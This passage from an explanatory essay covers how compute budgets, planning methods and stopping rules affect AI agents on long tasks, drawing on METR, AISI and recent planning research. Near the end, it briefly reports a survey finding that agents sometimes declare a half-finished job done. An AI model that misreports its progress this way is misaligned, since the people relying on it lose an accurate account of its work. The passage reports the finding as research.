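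These numbers resemble the combinatorial explosion, but METR's curve gives similar ones even if the horizon grows as a power of the budget. On the curve, the odds of success on a given task are (*h*/*t*)<sup>*β*</sup>. If *β* is 1 and *h* grows as the budget to the power 0.65, going from 50 to 80 per cent success quadruples the odds and takes 8.4 times the tokens. Going from 80 to 99 per cent multiplies the tokens by a further 139. An agent can therefore handle longer tasks at a fixed success rate with a fairly modest increase in budget, but making it nearly certain to succeed takes an impractically large one.

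### Starting over and the half-life

An agent might also use a larger budget just to start again after each failure. A simple model from the philosopher Toby Ord's *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) can be used to calculate how much this would help. Ord assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute a human would need for the task, as in the constant-accuracy formula *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. The 50 per cent horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80 per cent horizon is about a third of the half-life, and the 99 per cent horizon is about a seventieth.

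In this model, the average number of attempts an agent needs doubles with every half-life of task length, so the budget it needs grows exponentially. But over a single twentyfold increase in budget, starting over after failed attempts can produce a gain similar to the one AISI measured. Suppose an agent has an 80 per cent horizon of 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens, its token use grows in proportion to task length, and it can tell whether an attempt has worked. Its half-life is then 6.2 hours. With 50 million tokens it can make four attempts at a ten-hour task, each with a 33 per cent chance of success, and succeeds about 80 per cent of the time. Starting over would therefore raise its horizon from 2 hours to 10, compared with the 14 that AISI measured.

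The two explanations differ much more at a billion tokens, where starting over would give a horizon of about 27 hours and the power law about 98. The nearest evidence comes from MirrorCode, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode to make progress that would have taken a human engineer weeks. This favours the power law, but MirrorCode involves a different kind of work, and making progress on a task is not the same as succeeding 80 per cent of the time.

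Starting over also works only if failures are partly a matter of chance, because an agent that always fails a task gains nothing from another attempt. In METR's data, an agent's attempts at the same task usually all succeed or all fail. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that this was true of 83 per cent of the sets of attempts. If attempts were independent, the figure would be about 60 per cent.

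### Does the risk of failure fall along the way?

Ord changed his mind about the constant failure rate in 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used a more flexible formula, in which an agent succeeds with probability

2<sup>−(*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup></sup>

The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as tasks get longer if *k* is below 1. The analysis put *k* below 1 for every model, mostly at around 0.6, and at about 0.37 for people. People would therefore do better than agents with the same 50 per cent horizon on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

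The table compares the formulas for an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours:

| Formula | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes | 6% |
| Formula with *k* = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 20% |
| METR's curve, *β* = 1 | 2.5 hours | 6 minutes | 20% |

METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the formula with *k*, but Ord slightly favours the formula because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. He concludes that the horizons for 99 per cent success, a rate much useful work would require, are very uncertain.

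A falling curve of this kind can appear even if an agent becomes no less likely to fail as it works through a task. Ord mentioned this problem in his original essay, and Zhao proves it for the curves in use. Suppose half of all tasks are harder, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are easier, with a half-life of ten hours. Average success falls by 28 per cent as task length increases from zero to one hour, but by only 7 per cent between nine hours and ten. The risk of failure per hour is constant within each kind of task. The average falls more slowly for long tasks because nearly all the successes at that length come from the easier kind.

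Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, an agent is as likely to succeed in both of two attempts at a one-hour task as in one attempt at a two-hour task. The two successes are more likely if the rate rises during a task, and less likely if it falls. When Zhao made this comparison with METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. In METR's earlier data, the five strongest models all showed a rising rate. In the later data, three of the five strongest models that Zhao could test across separate batches of runs showed a rising rate, but none of ten models did when he included only tasks with measured human times.

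Zhao's conclusions depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm, for example that tasks of different lengths have the same mix of difficulty. The results might also mean that long tasks are harder for agents than the time people need for them would indicate. To find out, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

### Which tasks benefit from more tokens

AISI's horizon results come from cybersecurity, where an agent can usually tell whether something has worked. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether other work benefits from a larger budget in the same way. They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 the same simple agent program and let them compact their histories. An agent could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but the run stopped if three answers in a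 row were essentially the same. Each agent made ten runs per task. In five, it learned whether each answer was right, and in the other five, it learned only that its answer had been saved.

The five benchmarks were FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), TerminalBench (command-line tasks), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) and HealthBench (medical conversations). The table shows how much average scores rose between the largest budget evaluators normally use and the study's limit. It also gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, because some limits were much further above the usual budget than others.

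| Benchmark | Usual budget | Limit in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | Mostly newer ones |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 | All six |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 | One or two |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 | Three |
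| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | None |

McFadyen and colleagues write that the two software benchmarks have little room for improvement beyond the usual budgets. For TerminalBench, that is mainly because the budget limit was only 1.4 times the usual maximum. TerminalBench scores were still rising almost as fast as those on FrontierMath, whose result rests on twelve problems. HealthBench scores did level off, since more than 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference.

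McFadyen and colleagues also used results from AISI's cybersecurity tests. On the short tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On a longer exercise, which has 32 milestones and would take a human expert about 20 hours, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The oldest of the five levelled off because it could not complete any more milestones, and the newest because it had already completed most of them. AISI says that no model finished the exercise with a budget below 30 million tokens.

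Outside cybersecurity, most failed runs stopped before using up their tokens. Among failed runs in which the agent learned whether its answers were right, 39 per cent used up their tokens on TerminalBench, 14 per cent on FrontierMath, 8 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam and about 1 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro. The rest stopped because the agent kept giving the same answer. A larger budget would not have helped those runs unless the agent could also find a new approach.

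Feedback sometimes helped agents find a correct answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting an agent answer again raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points when it was told that its earlier answers were wrong, and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. The difference was not statistically clear on the other three benchmarks, perhaps because agents working on code or calculations can often check their own results.

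These scores overstate how well agents do without feedback, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. A user who receives twelve answers still has to find the correct one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

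### One long run or several short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also divided each benchmark's full token budget among ten separate runs and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded. This raised success from 41.7 to 60.6 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1 to 78.4 per cent on HealthBench. On the three benchmarks where the agent works in a computer environment, the gain was between 2.8 and 6.3 points. In those environments, ten runs did better than one only when the total budget reached millions of tokens, because a run with too few tokens achieves nothing. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse with ten runs than with one long run.

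Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, studied much longer runs, of up to 100 million tokens. They used fourteen problems without a known best solution, such as packing shapes tightly or making a program run faster, so they could score an agent's progress throughout. They tested four agents, each built on a different company's model, with five runs per problem.

The study measured progress with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Independent attempts are a natural baseline. If one side keeps the best of *n* attempts and the other keeps the best of *m*, each of the *n* + *m* attempts is equally likely to be the best overall, so the first side wins with odds of *n* to *m*. Making ten times as many attempts therefore gains 400 points on any problem.

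At small budgets, several agents gained more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, so they were benefiting from their earlier work. By the largest budgets, every agent's gains had fallen below that rate on the fourteen problems combined, and extra tokens would have been better used on a fresh start. On one packing problem, three runs sharing 100 million tokens beat one long run by 264 points, equivalent to winning 82 per cent of comparisons, and beat ten short runs by 355 points.

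Liu and colleagues compared agents with past contestants in long programming competitions. The agents' progress flattened within about a day, although better solutions were still possible. The best people kept improving and overtook the agents within days. Comparing agents with the top ten contestants may exaggerate the difference, since people whose late ideas worked are more likely to finish in the top ten. Even so, the result suggests that agents learn less from long work on a single problem than skilled people do.

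### What the extra length costs

Tokens cost money, so an agent's budget can also be measured in dollars. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord compared the cost of agents and people per hour of human work. He divided the cost of running an agent on a task at its horizon by the time the task would take a person, using a chart from METR in which an engineer costs about $120 an hour.

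Each agent was cheapest per hour at a certain task length, and longer tasks cost much more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The total cost therefore rose about 25-fold, from about $10 to $240, for a task less than three times as long. The older model o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, and still failed half the time. Ord concluded that the gap between what agents can do in principle and what is economically feasible would keep growing. He warned that the chart covered few models and that its prices for OpenAI's models were probably too high.

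AISI's results support part of this conclusion. Tasks seven times as long took twenty times the tokens, which is nearly three times as many tokens per hour of human work. But in the March study, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60. If runs in the July study also cost less than $60, a 14-hour task would cost less than $5 per hour of human work. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, but it suggests that agents still cost far less than people on these tasks.

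To account for failed runs, AISI and Irregular divided the total cost of all attempts at a set of difficult tasks by the number of successes. This cost per success fell at first as the budget grew, because more runs had time to finish, but then rose as more of the money went to runs that had already gone wrong. A larger budget can therefore still increase the number of successes after the cost per success has started to rise.

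Given unlimited time, a blind search through all possible proofs would settle any conjecture that has a formal proof or disproof, because Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, could test each one. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of what AI systems can settle within a fixed budget, using 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe how five AI systems tried to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent, solving two of the 68.

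According to Epoch AI, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by about the end of October 2026, with or without AI. This count doesn't show how much more than $300 a typical solution costs, because it includes Epoch AI's own runs and the others who worked on the problems had no common budget. Each system also had only one attempt per problem, limited to 72 hours, so some attempts may have run out of time before they ran out of money.

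### When the world is hard to predict

In most of these tests, little changes except through the agent's own actions, whereas many real plans depend on other people and on events nobody controls. Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that planning far ahead gains little in such a world because prediction is so difficult. They considered their claims more likely to be true than false, but not proven.

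Suppose a two-year plan depends on a new forecast every month, and each forecast has a 90 per cent chance of being right. All 24 will be right only 8 per cent of the time. More computation can't raise that number if the necessary information doesn't exist yet. A planner with a very large budget would then have little advantage over one that looked only a few months ahead.

One reply is that a planner doesn't need all 24 forecasts to be right, because it can change its plan each month. If so, long projects are possible despite poor forecasts, but detailed plans for the distant future are worth little. The results from the simulated software company in *CEO-Bench* fit both points. The best agents made money by revising their decisions as they went, but a fixed rule that planned nothing in advance did even better.

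Long tasks also differ in how predictable they are. Rebuilding a program may take weeks, but the same code gets the same test results on the last day as on the first. AISI expects extra tokens to help most in work like this, where an agent can check its work and recover from mistakes, and less where feedback is missing, late or unreliable. On that view, an agent's success at a 14-hour cybersecurity task is weak evidence about how it would run a business for 14 hours, let alone for a year.

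## Ways to make long plans affordable

A larger budget lets an agent complete longer tasks, but task length usually grows more slowly than the budget. The alternative is to find the same plan with less work. Bylander's theorem makes it very unlikely that any method is fast on every problem, so each way of saving work either relies on knowledge about the problem or gives a weaker guarantee.

### Subgoals

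If every state allows ten actions, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible 20-step sequences, and a blind search that checks a billion a second would take 3,200 years to try them all. If someone supplies intermediate states, or subgoals, at steps 5, 10 and 15, the planner has four five-step searches with 4 × 10<sup>5</sup> sequences in total, which take 0.4 milliseconds. The search time depends mainly on the longest stretch between subgoals. Subgoals at steps 17, 18 and 19 leave a first stretch of 17 steps, which still takes about three years to search.

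Most subgoals are conditions that many states meet, such as having a certain block on another, and a planner may have to undo one subgoal to reach the next. In the 1980s, Richard Korf called a set of subgoals serializable if a planner can achieve them in some order without undoing any it has already achieved.

A well-known example from Blocksworld shows how easily splitting a goal into subgoals can go wrong. Block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If the planner first gets A onto B, it must take A off again before it can move B. If it starts with B on C, the quickest way is to put B straight onto C while C is still on A, but the planner must then take the stack apart to get at A. Three moves are enough if the planner starts with a useful subgoal that isn't part of the goal, putting C on the table, and then puts B on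 C and A on B.

In Rubik's Cube, a player who has put some pieces in place can't position the rest without disturbing the finished ones. Korf's program therefore learned fixed sequences of moves that restore the finished pieces by the end. With a table of these sequences, it could solve the puzzle one subgoal at a time without search, though its solutions were longer than necessary.

A planner can search far fewer sequences even if its subgoals are imperfect. Suppose it has ten candidates for each of the three intermediate states and learns only at the end whether it chose well. It may then have to search from 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 starting points, at 10<sup>5</sup> sequences each. That is about 10<sup>8</sup> sequences, which takes a tenth of a second. Savitch's method is so slow because it has no shortlist and tries every state as a midpoint.

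### Hierarchies

A hierarchical planner starts with a large task, such as delivering a parcel, and a library of methods for breaking tasks into smaller ones. One method might be to load the parcel onto a lorry, drive to the address and unload. The planner considers only the action sequences that the methods can produce. If a 20-step plan consists of five tasks, and the library has two methods for each, there are just 32 plans to try.

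This works only if somebody has written the methods that a problem needs. Without them, the planner can't find a plan even if one exists. Hierarchies can also make planning harder. Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau proved in the 1990s that if methods can call themselves and one another without restriction, no program can decide in every case whether a plan exists.

Language models can write the upper levels of a hierarchy, but they often do so before they know enough about the situation. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compared web agents' subgoals with those written by people, before and after the agents had explored the websites. For subgoals written in PDDL, the planning language, perfect matches fell from 67.7 to 59.0 per cent after exploration, and missing steps rose from 2.2 to 14.5 per cent. Yet the agents completed significantly more of the revised subgoals, which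 suggests that a plan can look sensible to a person and still not fit the website.

Agents may also follow a bad plan faithfully. In *FlowPlan* (2026), a coding agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 plans each repair on a simplified graph of the program before it edits the code. Its edits matched its own plan in 91 per cent of sessions, but only 39 per cent of sessions matched the reference repair. The second measure is strict, since a different edit may also fix a fault, but the results suggest that this agent had more trouble choosing a repair than carrying one out.

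### General policies with a few choices

The rule for Tower of Hanoi solves the puzzle for any number of disks without search. In *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*, Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) have a language model write such rules for a whole planning domain. The rules also mark the few decisions that do need search.

These policies have registers, which hold objects, and modes, which order the rules. In a domain where a ferry carries cars across a river, a register holds the next car, and the modes cycle through selecting, boarding, crossing and unloading. An ordinary rule must be safe whatever object it picks, but a "choose" rule needs only one candidate that works, because the planner can come back to it and try another. In Sokoban, for example, if pushing one of two boxes could make the level unsolvable, a choose rule can still allow both pushes,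 but an ordinary rule cannot.

Drexler and colleagues' policy for Peg Solitaire has only five rules. In this game, the player jumps one peg over a neighbouring peg and removes the peg that was jumped, repeating this until one peg is left. Two rules choose a peg and the place where it lands, a third makes the jump, and a fourth ends the move. The fifth makes the last jump. Each pass through the first four rules reduces the number of pegs, and none of those rules can raise it, so the policy can't run forever. Drexler and colleagues accept only policies for which a program can verify this kind of progress in every loop.

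The same requirement limits the length of a plan. A run never has more steps than there are possible combinations of the current mode and the values of the features the rules use, such as the number of pegs. If the same combination occurred twice, the steps in between would form a loop, and by the requirement some feature would have moved in only one direction during that loop. Its value would then be different at the end, so the combination couldn't be the same.

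With five modes, two yes-or-no features and one count that takes up to 100 values, there are at most 5 × 2<sup>2</sup> × 100 = 2,000 records. With three such counts, there are at most 20 million. This limit can be large, but for a fixed policy it grows only polynomially with the number of objects.

Because runs are short and never loop, the procedure can follow one path at a time and store only that path, without a list of visited states. A*, by contrast, would have stored five million states for 16 balls in GRIPPER. The procedure can take a long time, though, because if a run makes up to *k* real choices with at most *B* candidates each, it may have to try about *B*<sup>*k*</sup> combinations. The exponent is the number of real choices, not the number of steps, so ten choices among five candidates make up to 9.8 million combinations whether the plan has 50 steps or 5,000.

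Policies of this kind cannot solve two of the puzzles from the complexity results in general. One is Tower of Hanoi, whose shortest plans grow exponentially with the number of disks and eventually exceed any polynomial, so no such policy can solve it for every number of disks. A simple rule solves the puzzle without search, but these features cannot measure the rule's progress because a count of the remaining moves would need exponentially many values.

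For Sokoban, the proof that none of these policies can solve every solvable level depends on the unproven but widely held assumption that NP does not equal PSPACE. If one of them could, every solvable level would have a plan of polynomial length, so deciding whether a level has a solution would be in NP. That problem is PSPACE-complete, so NP would then equal PSPACE.

Drexler and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to write the policies and to look for problems on which they failed. In most domains where the final policy made no choices, the first proposal was good enough, and the tokens cost $1.07 to $2.46. Freecell, Sokoban and two other hard domains each took 11 to 20 proposals and cost $30 to $73. Nearly all the training problems had at most 65 objects, while the test problems had up to 19,615. The table shows how many test problems were solved. LAMA, BFWS and Levitron are general-purpose planners.

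| Test problems | LAMA | BFWS | Levitron | Learned policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 competition, nine domains without choices (810) | 521 | 463 | 586 | 810 |
| 2023 competition, Sokoban (90) | 41 | 46 | 44 | 40 |
| Autoscale, 23 domains without choices (690) | 513 | 404 | 531 | 676 |
| Autoscale, ten domains with choices (300) | 193 | 201 | 237 | 183 |
| All 1,890 | 1,268 | 1,114 | 1,398 | 1,709 |

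The policies lead only because of the domains where they never search. In the domains where choices are necessary, all three planners solve more problems in total than the policies. Results vary widely among those domains. The policies solved all 30 Woodworking problems, compared with 16 for the best planner, but only 3 of 30 Autoscale Sokoban problems, compared with 27. The planners also had a harder task, because they must work in any domain without training. Drexler and colleagues prove that a policy always stops and that it solves its training problems, but on new problems it may stop without a plan.

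A weak policy can therefore do more harm than a weak heuristic like those Corrêa and colleagues generated, because the policy may rule out every plan, while the heuristic only slows the search.

### Handing the search to a planner

If a problem is new but easy to describe, a language model can write the description and leave the search to a classical planner. In LLM+P, which Bo Liu and co-workers published in 2023, a person supplies a PDDL description of the domain. The model translates the problem from ordinary language into PDDL, the planner looks for a plan, and the model translates the result back. In some later systems, including the system of agents that raised GPT-5.4's scores on PlanBench, models write the domain description too.

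The number of model calls no longer depends on the length of the plan, but the chance of a translation error depends on the length of the description. If a model gets each fact right 99.9 per cent of the time, it translates a problem with 200 facts correctly about 82 per cent of the time, whether the plan has 20 steps or 2,000. This works very well for Tower of Hanoi, because a few dozen facts describe a puzzle that takes a million moves.

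A translation error can be hard to notice because checking the plan against the translated description won't reveal it. If the model leaves out the fact that a lorry uses fuel, the planner will return a plan that is correct for the description it received, but the lorry will run out of fuel on the road. An omission can also make a solvable problem unsolvable as described, so the planner reports that no plan exists.

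The planner also needs a full list of actions and their effects, which few office tasks have, and it may run out of memory on a large problem even if the model translated it perfectly. If the user insists on the shortest plan, the GRIPPER results apply again.

An outside program can also check plans instead of finding them. The model proposes a plan, the checker reports the first invalid step, and the model tries again. Subbarao Kambhampati and co-workers argued for this arrangement in 2024. The program can check a thousand-step plan almost instantly, but if the model gets plans of that length right only once in a million tries, and the reports don't improve its next try, it will need about a million tries to produce a valid one.

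The reason to delegate to a planner used to be that models could hardly plan at all. Gemini 3.1 Pro can now compete with the best planners on its own, so the main reasons left are that a planner needs far less computation and can find optimal plans.

### Voting on every step

A model that makes a mistake in one step out of a thousand has almost no chance of completing a million steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues addressed this by correcting errors at every step in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their system, MAKER, solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks without a wrong move, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before it answers.

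MAKER makes a separate request for every move. A request contains the rules, the current position and the previous move, and asks for the next move and the resulting position. The history never builds up, so the model can't be misled by its own earlier mistakes, and no call costs more than the first. MAKER repeats each request until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability *p* and all its wrong answers agree, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right answer with probability

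1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of a perfect run. The average number of answers per step is about *k*/(2*p* − 1). For 20 disks and a 95 per cent chance of a perfect run, the formulas give:

| Wrong answers | Lead needed | Answers per step | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3.0 | 3.2 million |
| 1% | 4 | 4.1 | 4.3 million |
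| 10% | 8 | 10 | 10.5 million |
| 40% | 42 | 210 | 220 million |

GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was around 0.1 per cent, and Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes. At that error rate, a task a thousand times longer needs a lead only one vote larger. The cost for *s* steps grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*, so a long plan costs little more per step than a short one. It still needs at least one call per step, and each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi still doubles the number of steps.

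This works only with voting at every step. If each request covers many moves, two answers rarely agree on all of them, and the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per request. With a 1 per cent error rate, using 100 moves per request costs about twice as much as using one, and using 1,000 costs about 17,000 times as much, according to Meyerson and colleagues' formula.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a wrong first answer to a request doesn't make a second answer more likely to be wrong. This was mostly true. In two runs over 10,000 random steps, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same step wrong twice. But in the full run, more steps had two wrong answers than chance would explain. The worst, step 10,241, took 18 votes. In the wrong answers to that step, the model mistook the bottom disk of a peg for the top one.

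MAKER reduces such errors by discarding any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted. Answers over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time, a hundred times the usual rate. In one of them, the model wrongly treated moving a disk from beneath another as legal. It then went back and forth over which of three "legal" moves the rules required until it ran out of tokens.

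The result applies only to execution, because every prompt contained the simple rule that solves the puzzle. No call required planning, and a short program could follow the same rule in about a second. Meyerson and colleagues say they supplied the strategy to study execution separately.

MAKER therefore needs someone to have divided the task into steps that a model usually gets right. If a wrong answer is more common than the right one at any step, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. In another small test, models divided multiplication problems into parts themselves and voted on the divisions as well as the answers. They solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with two six-digit numbers. But multiplication divides naturally into parts, and it's unclear how many practical tasks do.

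### Planning once and replanning after a failure

The usual agent loop calls the model after every action, even when the result was what the plan required. An agent can instead write all its tool calls at the start, let a program run them, and call the model again only if one fails. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on about 3,000 questions that agents answer from databases or Wikipedia.

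One example question is whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. The plan has four calls: look up Google, look up Instagram, find Instagram's parent company, and compare the two companies' employee counts. Later calls refer to the results of earlier ones by number, so the agent can write the whole plan before finding out who owns Instagram. If a call returns nothing, the model uses what has happened so far to write a new plan for the rest.

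Planning first usually gave about the same accuracy and used a half to a third of the tokens. The ratio varied from 1.3 to 4.7 for the text the models read, and the saving was greatest where the descriptions of the tools were long, since a step-by-step agent reads them again at every call. Some of the twenty combinations of model and question set were exceptions:

| Questions | Model | Right, planning first | Right, step by step | Tokens read, planning first | Tokens read, step by step |
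|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | GPT-5-mini | 90.1% | 91.2% | 21,144 | 97,239 |
| GrailQA | Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5% | 69.1% | 14,493 | 51,923 |
| GraphQ | Qwen3-235B | 62.0% | 59.4% | 20,643 | 27,551 |
| HotpotQA, combined questions | Qwen3-235B | 51.7% | 61.5% | 23,911 | 33,917 |

Gemini 3 Flash did much worse on two of the question sets when it worked step by step than when it planned first, partly because it often repeated the exact search that had just found nothing. On the combined HotpotQA questions, it did this at least once in 45.5 per cent of cases when working step by step and in 5.9 per cent when planning first. When Otani and colleagues made the search tool return only one document, the figures rose to 66.9 and 13.9 per cent. They suspect that a model reconsiders its approach when it has to rewrite the whole remaining plan, but tends to try the same thing again when asked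 for just the next action.

Planning all the steps first depends on failures being obvious. In these tests, the program made a new plan when a call returned no valid result. If a search for Instagram's owner returned the wrong company, the program would carry on and compare the wrong numbers. The questions also take few steps, and lookups have no side effects. An agent that sends messages or deletes files has more reason to check each result before the next action. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined data tasks and think step-by-step planning may still be better for exploration.

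The cost may fall by less than the token count, because caching already makes it cheap to reread the same tool descriptions.

### Knowing when to stop

A planner with an unknown time limit should find some plan early, as Hansen and Zhou's anytime search does. In the building with the locked doors, with a weight of 3, their search expands the hall and rooms A, B and C and finds the four-door route. Room D is still on the open list with an *f* of 3, so this route is at most one door longer than the shortest. If there is time, the search expands D and E and finds the three-door route.

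Once the search has found a plan, it ignores every state whose *f* is at least the cost of the best plan so far. When no other states remain, that plan must be optimal. Here this takes six expansions, one more than A* needed. Hansen and Zhou prove that their search always ends with an optimal plan, and note that it usually finds this plan well before it can prove that nothing better exists. A user who stops early therefore often has an optimal plan, but no proof that it is optimal.

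An agent also has to decide whether to stop planning early. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of this decision around 1990. In their theory, a computation is worth doing if it is expected to improve the agent's final choice of action by more than the computation costs. Suppose an agent has found a trip for $400, and another search costs $2 and has a 10 per cent chance of finding one that is $50 cheaper. The search is worth $5 on average, so the agent should make it. If the chance falls to 3 per cent, the search is worth only $1.50, so the agent should book the $400 trip.

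Those chances are hard to know, and working them out also takes computation. Russell and Wefald simplified the problem by judging each computation as if it were the last. This can make a planner stop too soon, because two searches may be useful only together, like looking up a cheap flight and then a hotel near its airport.

Russell and Devika Subramanian later extended the question from single decisions to whole programs. In their definition from the 1990s, a program is bounded optimal if no other program for the same machine would do better on average in the environments it is meant for. By this standard, a planner that would eventually find the best route may be worse than a crude rule that acts in time. The definition states exactly what it means to do as well as possible within a budget, but finding such a program can itself be very hard.

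An agent can limit its token use even when it doesn't know how many tokens a task needs. It can try with a limit of 1 million tokens, then start again with 2 million, 4 million and so on. If the task needs 5 million, the agent succeeds on the fourth attempt, after using at most 15 million in total. The total is always less than four times what the task needs, provided that a large enough limit ensures success and the agent can recognise when it has succeeded. The method fails on an impossible task, because the limits keep doubling and no attempt succeeds.

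An agent that follows one line of action can't prove a task impossible by running out of new states, as a classical planner can, so it has to judge from its results whether to continue. The repeated searches in Otani and colleagues' tests suggest that models judge this poorly, since the model had information that the same request had just failed. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, describes the opposite mistake, in which an agent declares a half-finished job done. It also cites evidence that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information.

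For now, developers usually decide when an agent stops. Otani and colleagues, for example, allowed 30 tool calls and eight retries for each question. Developers can choose such limits by measuring how much extra work improves the results. *Efficient Agents* (2025) tested agents that revise their plan after every step, and raising the limit from four steps to eight increased accuracy from 58.5 to 69.8 per cent. Generating several candidates and keeping the best, by contrast, added a lot of cost for little gain.

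Meyerson and colleagues forecast the cost of their million-step run from the error rate and average answer length in a sample of steps. They could do this because they knew the number of steps and the steps were all much alike. An agent looking for the cause of a failed backup doesn't know how many steps remain or whether the next one will be routine.
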